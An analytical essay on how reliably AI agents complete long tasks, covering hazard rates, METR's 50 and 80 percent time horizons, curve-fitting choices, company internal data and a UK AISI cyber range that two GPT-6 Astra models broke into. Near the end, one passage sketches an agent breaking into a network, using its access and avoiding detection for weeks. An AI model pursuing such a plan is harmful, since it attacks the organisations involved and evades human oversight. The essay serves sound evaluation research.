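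In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, for example, a model did worse on the same 24 steps when the task went on to step 48. With the model's recommended settings, nearly all of the difference came at the end of the shorter task, on steps 19 to 24, where the model failed 1.8 percent of the time when the task stopped there and 13.4 percent of the time when it continued. Zhao then estimated κ both from the final results of tasks of different lengths, as with METR's data, and from the step-by-step record of the long tasks. The estimate from final results was higher in all five comparisons.

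The pooled κ of about 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work, and the corrected values above 1 are weak evidence that they become more likely to fail. A better test would give agents a short and a long version of the same task and record whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint. Zhao notes that test designers who already repeat runs could do this with little extra effort. METR's published data don't include any task in two lengths.

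### What happens inside a run

Researchers have mostly studied how errors build up step by step on artificial tasks, where a program can check every step. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, which needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

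The errors also became more frequent as the run went on. The scoring checked whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an early mistake was not counted again in every later total. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes. The growing conversation might make each step harder, or the model might be imitating its own earlier mistakes.

Both length and earlier errors mattered. The wrong answers they inserted into the record made later errors more likely, an effect they called "self-conditioning". A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. But even when they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. In very large models, the harm from length almost disappeared, at least over 100 turns, while self-conditioning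 remained.

This is direct evidence that the hazard rate rises within a run, though mainly for models that answer without reasoning first. Models that reason first did not self-condition, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. For models that don't reason, removing the earlier turns helped, and telling them to check their work helped only partly. But an agent can't simply discard its history, because it needs to know what it has already done.

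Reasoning does not guarantee a constant hazard rate either. Both models in Zhao's experiments reason before answering, and both were more likely to fail in the second half of a long chain. One completed all 48 steps 50 to 63 percentage points less often than it would have if the second half had been no riskier than the first. The other, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, fell short by 13 points on a 96-step chain.

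A single run can also have several hazard rates that behave differently. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model counted the records so far, added two numbers and flagged any record whose code had already appeared. In 20 runs it never lost count, and the rate at which it made errors in processing the current record stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 percent per step. But the rate at which it made its first error on duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

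The model made more errors later in the run at least partly because it had many more codes to keep apart, which made the task harder. It missed repeats of recent codes no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from repeats of codes it had seen 150 or 300 steps before, and from new codes that it wrongly flagged as old. There was one such false alarm in the first 200 steps of all the runs combined, and there were 39 in the next 200. Real projects often get harder in the same way, as an agent has more files and decisions to keep consistent.

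Serval's counter also shows how much repair can depend on outside information. When Serval made one past count in the record ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When Serval began every later message with the right number, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. An agent working alone would have to find the correct number itself.

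Full agents seem to fail in a different pattern from the one seen in the artificial tasks. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fatal error typically came in the first fifth of the run. They also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error tended to come early. If the hazard rate were constant and failures were rare, fatal errors would be spread evenly, with the median near the halfway point. In 37 of the 95 runs, the error lay in how the task was set up or in deciding what to do, not in carrying it out. If the risk of misunderstanding the task were concentrated at the start, the hazard rate would fall later even for an agent that never repaired anything.

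But the position of an error in a failed run is a biased measure of when agents go wrong. An agent that has gone wrong often keeps going, which lengthens the run and makes the error look earlier. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", for example, spent 81 of its 98 turns waiting. A high chance of failure would also make the median error earlier, even if that chance stayed constant, because few runs would get far before going wrong.

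Tests on newer models show that uncorrected errors remain a large part of the problem. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has agents analyze data over many turns, with later turns building on earlier results. Errors specific to long work, such as using the wrong version of an earlier result, made up 52 to 69 percent of failures, with GPT-5.4 the lowest and Kimi-K2.6 the highest. In the largest group, the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong result it had produced earlier. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

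Those figures are shares of the failures, not failure rates per turn, so they don't show whether new errors became more likely. One wrong result can spoil ten later turns even if the agent makes no further mistakes, and on a METR task all ten would count as one failure.

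## Why is the 80 percent horizon so much shorter than the 50 percent horizon?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a T50 of about 12 hours but a T80 of little more than one hour. If its hazard rate were constant, its T80 would be nearly four hours. The gap is wider because METR's success curve for this model falls very gradually as tasks get longer. Some of that gradual fall is real, and some comes from how METR fits the curve and from errors in the task lengths.

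### The slope of the curve

METR's logistic curve gives an agent's chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β),

where β (beta) is the slope. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of failure, (1 − p)/p, are equal to (t/T50)^β. At T50 they are one to one. At T80 the agent fails once for every four successes, so

(T80/T50)^β = 1/4, and therefore T80 = T50 × (1/4)^(1/β).

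If β is 1, T80 is a quarter of T50. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter and T80 is a sixteenth of T50. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so T20, the task length at which the agent succeeds one time in five, is longer than T50 by the same factor that T50 is longer than T80.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope on the original task suite as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. The formula above needs β per unit of natural logarithm, which is 0.6 divided by ln 2 (0.693), or 0.87. This makes T80 about a fifth of T50, whereas using 0.6 without converting it would make T80 a tenth of T50. Counting doublings gives the same answer as the converted slope. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.82, so it takes 2.3 halvings of length to bring the odds down from one at T50 to a quarter at T80.

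| Slope per doubling | β in the formula | Odds of failure when length doubles | T80 as a share of T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | × 1.28 | 1/47 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | × 1.49 | 1/11 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | × 1.82 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | × 2.01 | 1/4 |
| 0.85 | 1.23 | × 2.34 | 1/3 |

The slope depends on the tasks as well as on the agent. In a test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 81.7 percent of the time on videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent of the time on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR estimated that, at that rate of decline, the model's 50 percent horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes, while its 80 percent horizon would be a few minutes. The gap is this large mostly because a video's length has little to do with how hard a question about it is. METR leaves a test out of its main comparison if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, because length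 then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful.

### What METR has measured

| Agent | T50 | T80 | T80 as a share of T50 | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The first pair comes from the original study by Kwa and colleagues. The GPT-5 T80 is METR's August 2025 estimate, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The slopes follow from the formula.

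Between the first agent and the last, T50 grew twelvefold and T80 less than fivefold, so agents seem to be learning to do much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on shorter ones. The rows are not fully comparable, because the first two predate both METR's enlarged suite and its removal of the unintended penalty term in March 2026. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat, which generally lowered T80 and raised T50 for the strongest models. Without it, the T80 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 0.36 of its T50, so the correction makes the apparent widening of the gap between T50 and T80 larger.

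The bigger problem is that Opus 4.6 is close to the limit of what the suite can measure. Cotra's 95 percent confidence interval for its T50 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially. METR has published about 15 percent of its tasks, and excluding them lowers the model's T50 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 solved three of them every time and a fourth in 86 percent of runs, while its predecessor failed at least half of its runs on each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks, and the model is also strong on similar optimization work elsewhere, so the scores seem genuine.

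### Failures on easy tasks

In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry examined how much the horizons depend on the choice of curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. These failures have a surprisingly large effect on both horizons.

METR chooses the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9 percent success on an easy task, and the agent passes nine runs out of ten. That result is 39 times more probable if the true rate is 90 percent, so lowering the prediction improves the fit considerably. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, T50 and β, so it can't drop for the short tasks alone. The whole curve has to become flatter, which lowers T80. For a model whose T50 is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, flattening also raises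 T50, because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the predicted success rate low at that end of the curve.

Barry demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its T50 fell from 12 hours to nine, while its T80 almost doubled to more than two hours.

In his note on the limits of the measure, Kwa of METR points out that an agent can end up with a lower T80 after improving on tasks it passes only 20 percent of the time. Better results on long tasks flatten the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve crosses 80 percent at a shorter task length. A low T80 therefore doesn't always mean that the agent does poorly on tasks of about that length. Kwa says T80 began as something of an afterthought, a check on the main result.

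Barry tried about ten other methods. Some used curves that expect more failures on easy tasks. One capped success at 99.5 percent at any length, since research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 tries. Others fitted no curve and averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered T50 by up to 35 percent and raised T80 by up to 100 percent. If one method made both of the largest changes to Opus 4.6's horizons, T50 would be about 7 hours 50 minutes and T80 about 2 hours 20 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.30, close to the 0.32 of the constant-hazard model. The choice of curve could in principle explain most of the difference between a tenfold gap and a threefold one, but it can't eliminate the gap.

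To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model evidently adds more noise than information, which is a reason not to read much into the falling slopes in the table above. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a T50 of about 8 hours 20 minutes and a T80 of just over an hour and a half. The ratio of T80 to T50 is therefore close to the one-fifth that METR's average slope implies.

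### Errors in the task lengths

Task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimated that four in five of the times individual people took fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that four in five expert guesses fall within a factor of four.

These errors flatten the curve. T80 falls mainly because some long tasks are listed as short, and the agent often fails them. T50 rises for the strongest models because the lengths of the longest listed tasks are probably overestimated, as extreme values in noisy data tend to be. A model that passes those tasks gets credit for completing longer tasks than it did.

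Nobody can take the noise out of the data, but Barry could put more in. He added further random errors to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons moved, and extended the trend backwards to the point where there would be no errors at all. The results for Opus 4.6 were:

| Curve | T50, adjusted for noise | T80, adjusted for noise | T80 as a share of T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 0.17 |
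| Logistic with a 99.5 percent ceiling | 7 hours 4 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 0.20 |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.19 |
| Weibull | 6 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | 0.18 |

After the adjustment, T80 is between a fifth and a sixth of T50 on all four curves. That seems a better estimate of the real gap than the tenfold difference in the headline figures, and the gap shrinks mostly because T50 falls. But the method is rough, and Barry warns against relying too heavily on the adjusted numbers. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on T50 ranged from no change to a 150 percent increase.

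### Are the published T80s ten times too long?

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argued that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Moss reanalyzed the data with a model from educational testing, in which every task has its own difficulty.

When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, "80 percent success at one hour" can mean an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task of typical difficulty or on a one-hour task drawn at random. Suppose an agent has a T50 of four hours and a β of 1 on typical tasks, so its T80 on those tasks is one hour. Suppose also that half of the tasks at each length are as hard as typical tasks eight times longer, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks one-eighth as long. At one hour, the agent passes 97 percent of the easy tasks and 33 percent of the hard ones, for an average of 65 percent. Its T80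 on a random task is only 19 minutes. Its T50 is still four hours, because at that length its higher success rate on the easy tasks offsets its lower rate on the hard ones.

Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Moss is right that the horizon on random tasks matters more in practice, since someone who gives an agent a job rarely knows whether it is easy or hard for its length.

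METR's curve is already close to that definition, though. In the discussion below the post, Kwa replied that the fit uses every run at a given length, whether the task is hard or easy. Barry added that if a curve is fitted without a separate difficulty for each task, its slope reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew the statement that METR measures success on typical tasks, but doubted that METR's curve captures success on random ones either. Kwa and Barry's argument is stronger, because the success curve is an average over all tasks of a given length, and a logistic curve fitted to passes and failures estimates that average as closely as its shape allows.

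Barry had also built a Bayesian model using Moss's preferred definition, and it gave T80s about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the results differed because Moss's model treated errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty, whereas his own calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference. The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks wrong, but two careful analyses using the same definition gave results on opposite sides of METR's figure, so T80 is less certain than a number such as "25 minutes" suggests.

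### The flat stretch

All of these logistic curves assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They kept one slope for all models but used a single shared, flexible curve to estimate from the data how difficulty depends on length. Barry had tried flexible curves without success, probably because he fitted a separate one to each model.

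They also tested T80 directly. Their scoring rule adds 0.8 penalty points for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated T80, and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. These penalties balance on average at the length where the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the true T80 gets the lowest average score. On task families left out of the fit, two versions of the flexible curve did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures, including those for T80. Most of the improvement came from models with a T50 of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves were nearly the same.

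T80 is unstable between two and 30 minutes because success rates barely change with task length in that range. An agent with almost the same success rate on every task in the range would have a T80 of about two minutes if that rate were 79 percent, and about half an hour if it were 81 percent. The T80s that METR reported in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes), o3 (20 minutes) and GPT-5 (25 minutes) all fall in this range, so the gaps between them may reflect only small differences in success rate. Every estimate given above puts Opus 4.6's T80 past 30 minutes.

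### Why METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon

METR does not publish horizons above 80 percent reliability. An agent's 99 percent horizon is so short that measuring it would take many very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and time accurately.

Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a 21 percent chance of passing 30 different tasks in a row, so 30 tasks can't reliably distinguish it from one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row. A perfect record on about 300 tasks is therefore the minimum needed to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that an agent fails less than once in 100 tries. METR's suite has 228 tasks, with lengths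 from one second to 30 hours. Even if each band covered a tenfold range, five bands would need 1,500 tasks. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, because an agent that passes a task once usually passes it again, and repeats can't reveal a weakness on kinds of tasks the suite lacks.

Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2 percent have a broken scoring program or an impossible instruction, no agent can score above 98 percent, and every agent's 99 percent horizon comes out as zero. METR removed or revised 68 of its original 170 tasks in January 2026, many because of faults, so this standard is far from being met.

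METR also cannot read the 99 percent horizon off its existing curve. The table below compares the horizons that different curves give for an agent with a T50 of two hours. The logistic curve has METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling. One Weibull curve has the same T80 as the logistic, and the other has the same T20.

| Curve | T20 | T80 | T99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.6 hours | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds |
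| Logistic | 9.9 hours | 24 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull with the same T80 (κ = 0.71) | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Weibull with the same T20 (κ = 0.53) | 9.9 hours | 14 minutes | 2 seconds |

The logistic and the last Weibull curve agree on T50 and T20, but their 99 percent horizons differ about fifteenfold, or about eighteenfold with GPT-5's flatter slope. They differ because, on a logarithmic scale, a Weibull curve drops faster on long tasks than on short ones. To match an agent that still succeeds fairly often at ten hours, it has to be very flat, and a curve that flat predicts many failures on short tasks. The agent's results on ten-hour tasks can therefore change its calculated 99 percent horizon from half a minute to a couple of seconds, even though those results are hardly evidence of how often it fails trivial tasks.

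Hamilton's Weibull fits and METR's logistic predict the available data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which answer is right. Also, most of the tasks at those lengths are METR's single-step questions, such as the one about the shell script. Multiple-choice questions and other quick decisions are a poor test of how reliably an agent handles even very short real work with tools.

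### What parallel trends can show

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because T50 and T80 have. Their doubling times differed by only three days in the 2025 study, so the two trends are nearly parallel on a logarithmic chart.

Parallel lines mean that the ratio of T80 to T50, and therefore β in METR's formula, has stayed about the same. If agents had learned to complete longer tasks only through occasional lucky successes, T50 would have grown faster than T80. The pace of growth is also more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every treatment of the human times, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every task length by the same number would multiply T50 and T80 by that number too,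 so their ratio and growth rate would not change.

But the two trends are weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. When all models share one slope, which predicts best, the 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every model, so the trend lines have to be parallel. When METR fits each model's slope separately, the recent figures for Opus 4.6 depart from that pattern, but the errors are so large that the departure may not be real.

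Even if horizons grow at a steady pace, the date when agents reach a given length at a given reliability depends on the size of the gap between the two horizons. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss forecast that T80 would reach one month of human work in February 2029 on tasks of typical difficulty, but in October 2030 on tasks drawn at random. Both forecasts use the same trend, so the 20-month difference comes from how T80 is defined.

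Extending the trend to 99 percent also assumes that the rare failures on easy tasks become rarer at the same pace as the frequent failures on hard ones. The two kinds of failure may have different causes. An agent might fail a ten-hour task because it can't work out how the system fits together, and a one-minute task because it misread a file name. Better understanding would fix the first problem but might not help with the second. If careless mistakes make an agent fail one task in 50 whatever the length, its success rate can't reach 99 percent, so it has no 99 percent horizon, even if its T50 rises from 12 hours to 120.

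## How reliable are the best agents on long tasks now?

By METR's latest measurements, the best agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week. Agents inside OpenAI finish slightly under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a British government test, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every run they completed. All three results date from November or December 2026, and no single task length describes what agents can do across all of them.

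### METR's new measurements

METR's older suite ran short of hard tasks in the spring of 2026. To estimate an agent's T50, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually fails, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, along with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how often agents with different horizons should pass long tasks if their success curves have METR's average slope.

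| Agent's T50 | 8-hour task | 16-hour task | 30-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 65% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 hours | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| 80 hours | 88% | 80% | 70% |

An agent with a 40-hour T50 should pass more than half of even the longest tasks, so its T50 lies outside the data and METR can estimate it only by extending the fitted curve. The suite also has too few long tasks to separate strong agents well. METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all 31 were 16 hours long, a 40-hour agent would pass about six more than a 16-hour agent, and an 80-hour agent would pass only three or four more than the 40-hour agent. A few faulty tasks or wrong estimates of how long the tasks take humans could produce the same differences.

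Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in the update of 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If "a working week" means a T50 of 40 hours, METR's average slope implies a T80 of about eight hours. Both are rough. A reasonable change of method could double the T80, as it did on the older suite, and the timing error that ErnestScribbler considered would put the T50 anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Adding longer tasks doesn't fix the timing error, because few people will spend a week or more on a test so that METR can time them. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their title, which describes capabilities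 as "getting harder to measure". In October, Nguyen and Fithian had advised anyone adding longer tasks to publish diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, and METR's update has an appendix of diagnostics.

Even with that much uncertainty, progress has been faster than Cotra, a well-placed forecaster, expected. In January 2026, when the longest T50 on METR's chart was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, she predicted that the record at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40.

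The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, where the models did much worse. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely cause is the way developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told reporters he was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

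Two such tasks are far too few to estimate a time horizon for tasks that require judgment. The test-design result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human researchers' designs METR's staff would have found useful. But the results agree with METR's earlier finding that agents performed substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks, which can pass code that a colleague would not accept.

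### What OpenAI reports from its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that when the company's staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46 percent without help, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI took this as a sign that AI development could speed up (*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

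Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents also failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

The rise from 23 to 46 percent is fast. The odds of failure fell from about 3.3:1 to about 1.2:1. On a curve with METR's average slope, an agent's horizon would have to more than triple to improve its odds that much. Over seven or eight months, that would mean the horizon doubled every four to five months, only a little slower than on METR's suite.

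OpenAI described how it makes such estimates in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026). An AI agent reviewed work sessions and classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person, rather than by timing people as METR does. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

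Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose a quarter of the sessions had no clear outcome and agents succeeded in 46 percent of the rest. The success rate over all sessions could then be between 35 and 60 percent. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, since tasks with clear outcomes are also easier for agents to check as they work.

OpenAI also reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of the tasks of that length without help, whatever their overall success rate. This may understate how much they can do alone, because a researcher may step in when the agent is lost or just to save an hour with a one-line hint.

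The trend in success rates is harder to interpret than the current level, because the tasks change along with the agents. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate, based partly on what has worked. If they hand over more of the jobs that agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. For example, an agent might do only two kinds of work, succeeding at 79 percent of training-run checks and 25 percent of complex inference coding. If checks grew from 20 to 40 percent of its work, its overall success rate would rise from 36 to 47 percent.

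The bias can also go the other way. As researchers come to trust agents, they give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. There are signs of both biases at OpenAI. Its staff used agents for more high-level and longer tasks in August than in January, but they also used them notably more to monitor training runs, which agents do well. Sorting tasks by estimated human time only partly corrects for these biases, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The two biases are unlikely to cancel exactly, so the 23-point rise is better evidence that agents improved than of how much they improved.

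OpenAI's researchers evidently find such agents useful despite the failures. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices outside customers pay. The research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also believes it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with failing half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because a supervisor can reject an intern's bad work and ask again.

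### Are real horizons only minutes long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such company data to dispute the forecasts that rely on METR's chart. Naam calculated that benchmark trends implied a T80 of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The T80 that Naam estimated from OpenAI's internal data was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The figure for Google, which came from the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon, was 177 times shorter, or about nine minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal T80 grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

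OpenAI's published success rate roughly supports a T80 of 12 minutes. If agents complete 46 percent of tasks that take about three hours, their T50 is about two hours and 20 minutes. With METR's average slope, their T80 would be 28 minutes. With a flatter slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be 12 minutes. A flatter slope is plausible because company work is more varied than METR's tasks.

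The 26.7-hour figure is much less certain because METR did not measure it. Naam derived it by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, into METR horizons. With METR's average slope, a T80 of 26.7 hours would mean a T50 of more than three working weeks, but the T50 reported from METR's update is about one week. When Naam matched the benchmark estimates to the models that the companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The T80 of eight hours inferred above from METR's update would give a ratio of 40 for OpenAI, so the matched comparison seems the better guide.

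Critics objected that the index might be the wrong measure, and Naam responded to this and two other objections. One of the others was that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had used little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures. But Epoch's own tests give some reason to doubt that Anthropic's lead explains the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its staff's real work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index.

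The remaining objection was that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that can't. Even a small share of such tasks would greatly reduce an agent's T80. The table shows this effect for an agent with a T50 of four hours on possible tasks and METR's average slope, when impossible tasks are mixed in at every length.

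| Share of tasks that are impossible | T50 | T80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 13 minutes | None |

If 15 percent of tasks were impossible, this agent's horizons would be close to those estimated for OpenAI. Its T80 would fall by four-fifths even though its ability hadn't changed. From a T80 of ten minutes, you couldn't tell whether the agent was careless or its users were asking for things no one could do. Human researchers would fail the impossible tasks too, so a fair comparison would need their success rate on the same requests.

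Impossible tasks affect T50 much less, yet OpenAI's figure of two hours and 20 minutes is still about a seventeenth of METR's 40 hours. Much of this gap could come from how each group measures task length. METR times people new to a project, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on the repairs that Kwa and colleagues tested. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it lists at two hours would count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale.

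Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons are a poor guide to how much of an experienced researcher's work agents can take over. But the ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. They also exaggerate the difference in ability, because they compare the two sets of tasks at 80 percent success, where impossible requests distort the results most.

### A hacking test that two models always passed

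Internal company data understate what agents can do in some other fields. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an example on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI developed its recent ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

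GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI tested for comparison, failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and it did so only in April.

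Some of the conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. No defenders were looking for intruders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the models had no human help during the runs, and they had to find weaknesses that the builders had not planted. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now.

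Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. This result also comes from repeating one task, so it doesn't show how often the same models would get into other networks with similar security.

The jump from no successes to an unbroken run of them also shows that reliability on one task can change abruptly. METR's horizon rises smoothly partly because it averages over hundreds of tasks. But a model may fail a given task every time because it lacks a necessary ability, and its successor may have that ability and succeed nearly every time. A steady trend in the average horizon therefore gives little warning of when agents will become able to do a particular dangerous task, or of how reliable they will be at it then.

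Hacking suits current agents partly because they quickly learn whether an attempt has worked and, in a network without defenders, can fail many times without consequence. Anyone designing an AI evaluation lacks such quick feedback. But this can't fully explain why agents do better at hacking, since programmers can test inference code too, and OpenAI's agents still fail most of the complex tasks involving it. For now, the only way to know how reliable an agent is at a given kind of work is to test it on that work.

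A harmful plan would probably combine several kinds of task. Besides breaking into a network, an agent might have to decide how to use its access, deal with people and avoid detection for weeks. If it broke in successfully 95 percent of the time but made the later decisions well enough only 10 percent of the time, the whole plan would work in fewer than one attempt in ten.

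## How often does an agent succeed far beyond its horizon, and do repeated attempts help?

On a task ten times as long as its T50, an agent might succeed once in a thousand tries or once in eight, depending on which success curve is right. Either rate is too low for an employer to give it the job, but the difference matters a great deal if failing doesn't stop the agent from trying again.

### Three curves beyond T50

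Let x be the length of a task divided by the agent's T50, so x is 10 for a task ten times as long. The chance of success on each curve is then:

Constant hazard: 2^(−x)

Weibull with κ = 0.6: 2^(−x^0.6)

Logistic with a slope of 0.6 per doubling: 1 / (1 + x^0.866), where 0.866 is 0.6 divided by ln 2

On a task ten times as long as T50, the constant-hazard curve halves the chance of success ten times, to one in 1,024. The Weibull curve halves it only about four times (10^0.6 ≈ 4), to 6 percent. On the logistic curve, the odds of failure are 10^0.866, or about 7.3, to one, so the agent succeeds 12 percent of the time.

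| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × T50 | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 × T50 | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| 10 × T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 30 × T50 | 1 in a billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 × T50 | 1 in 10^30 | 0.002% | 2% |

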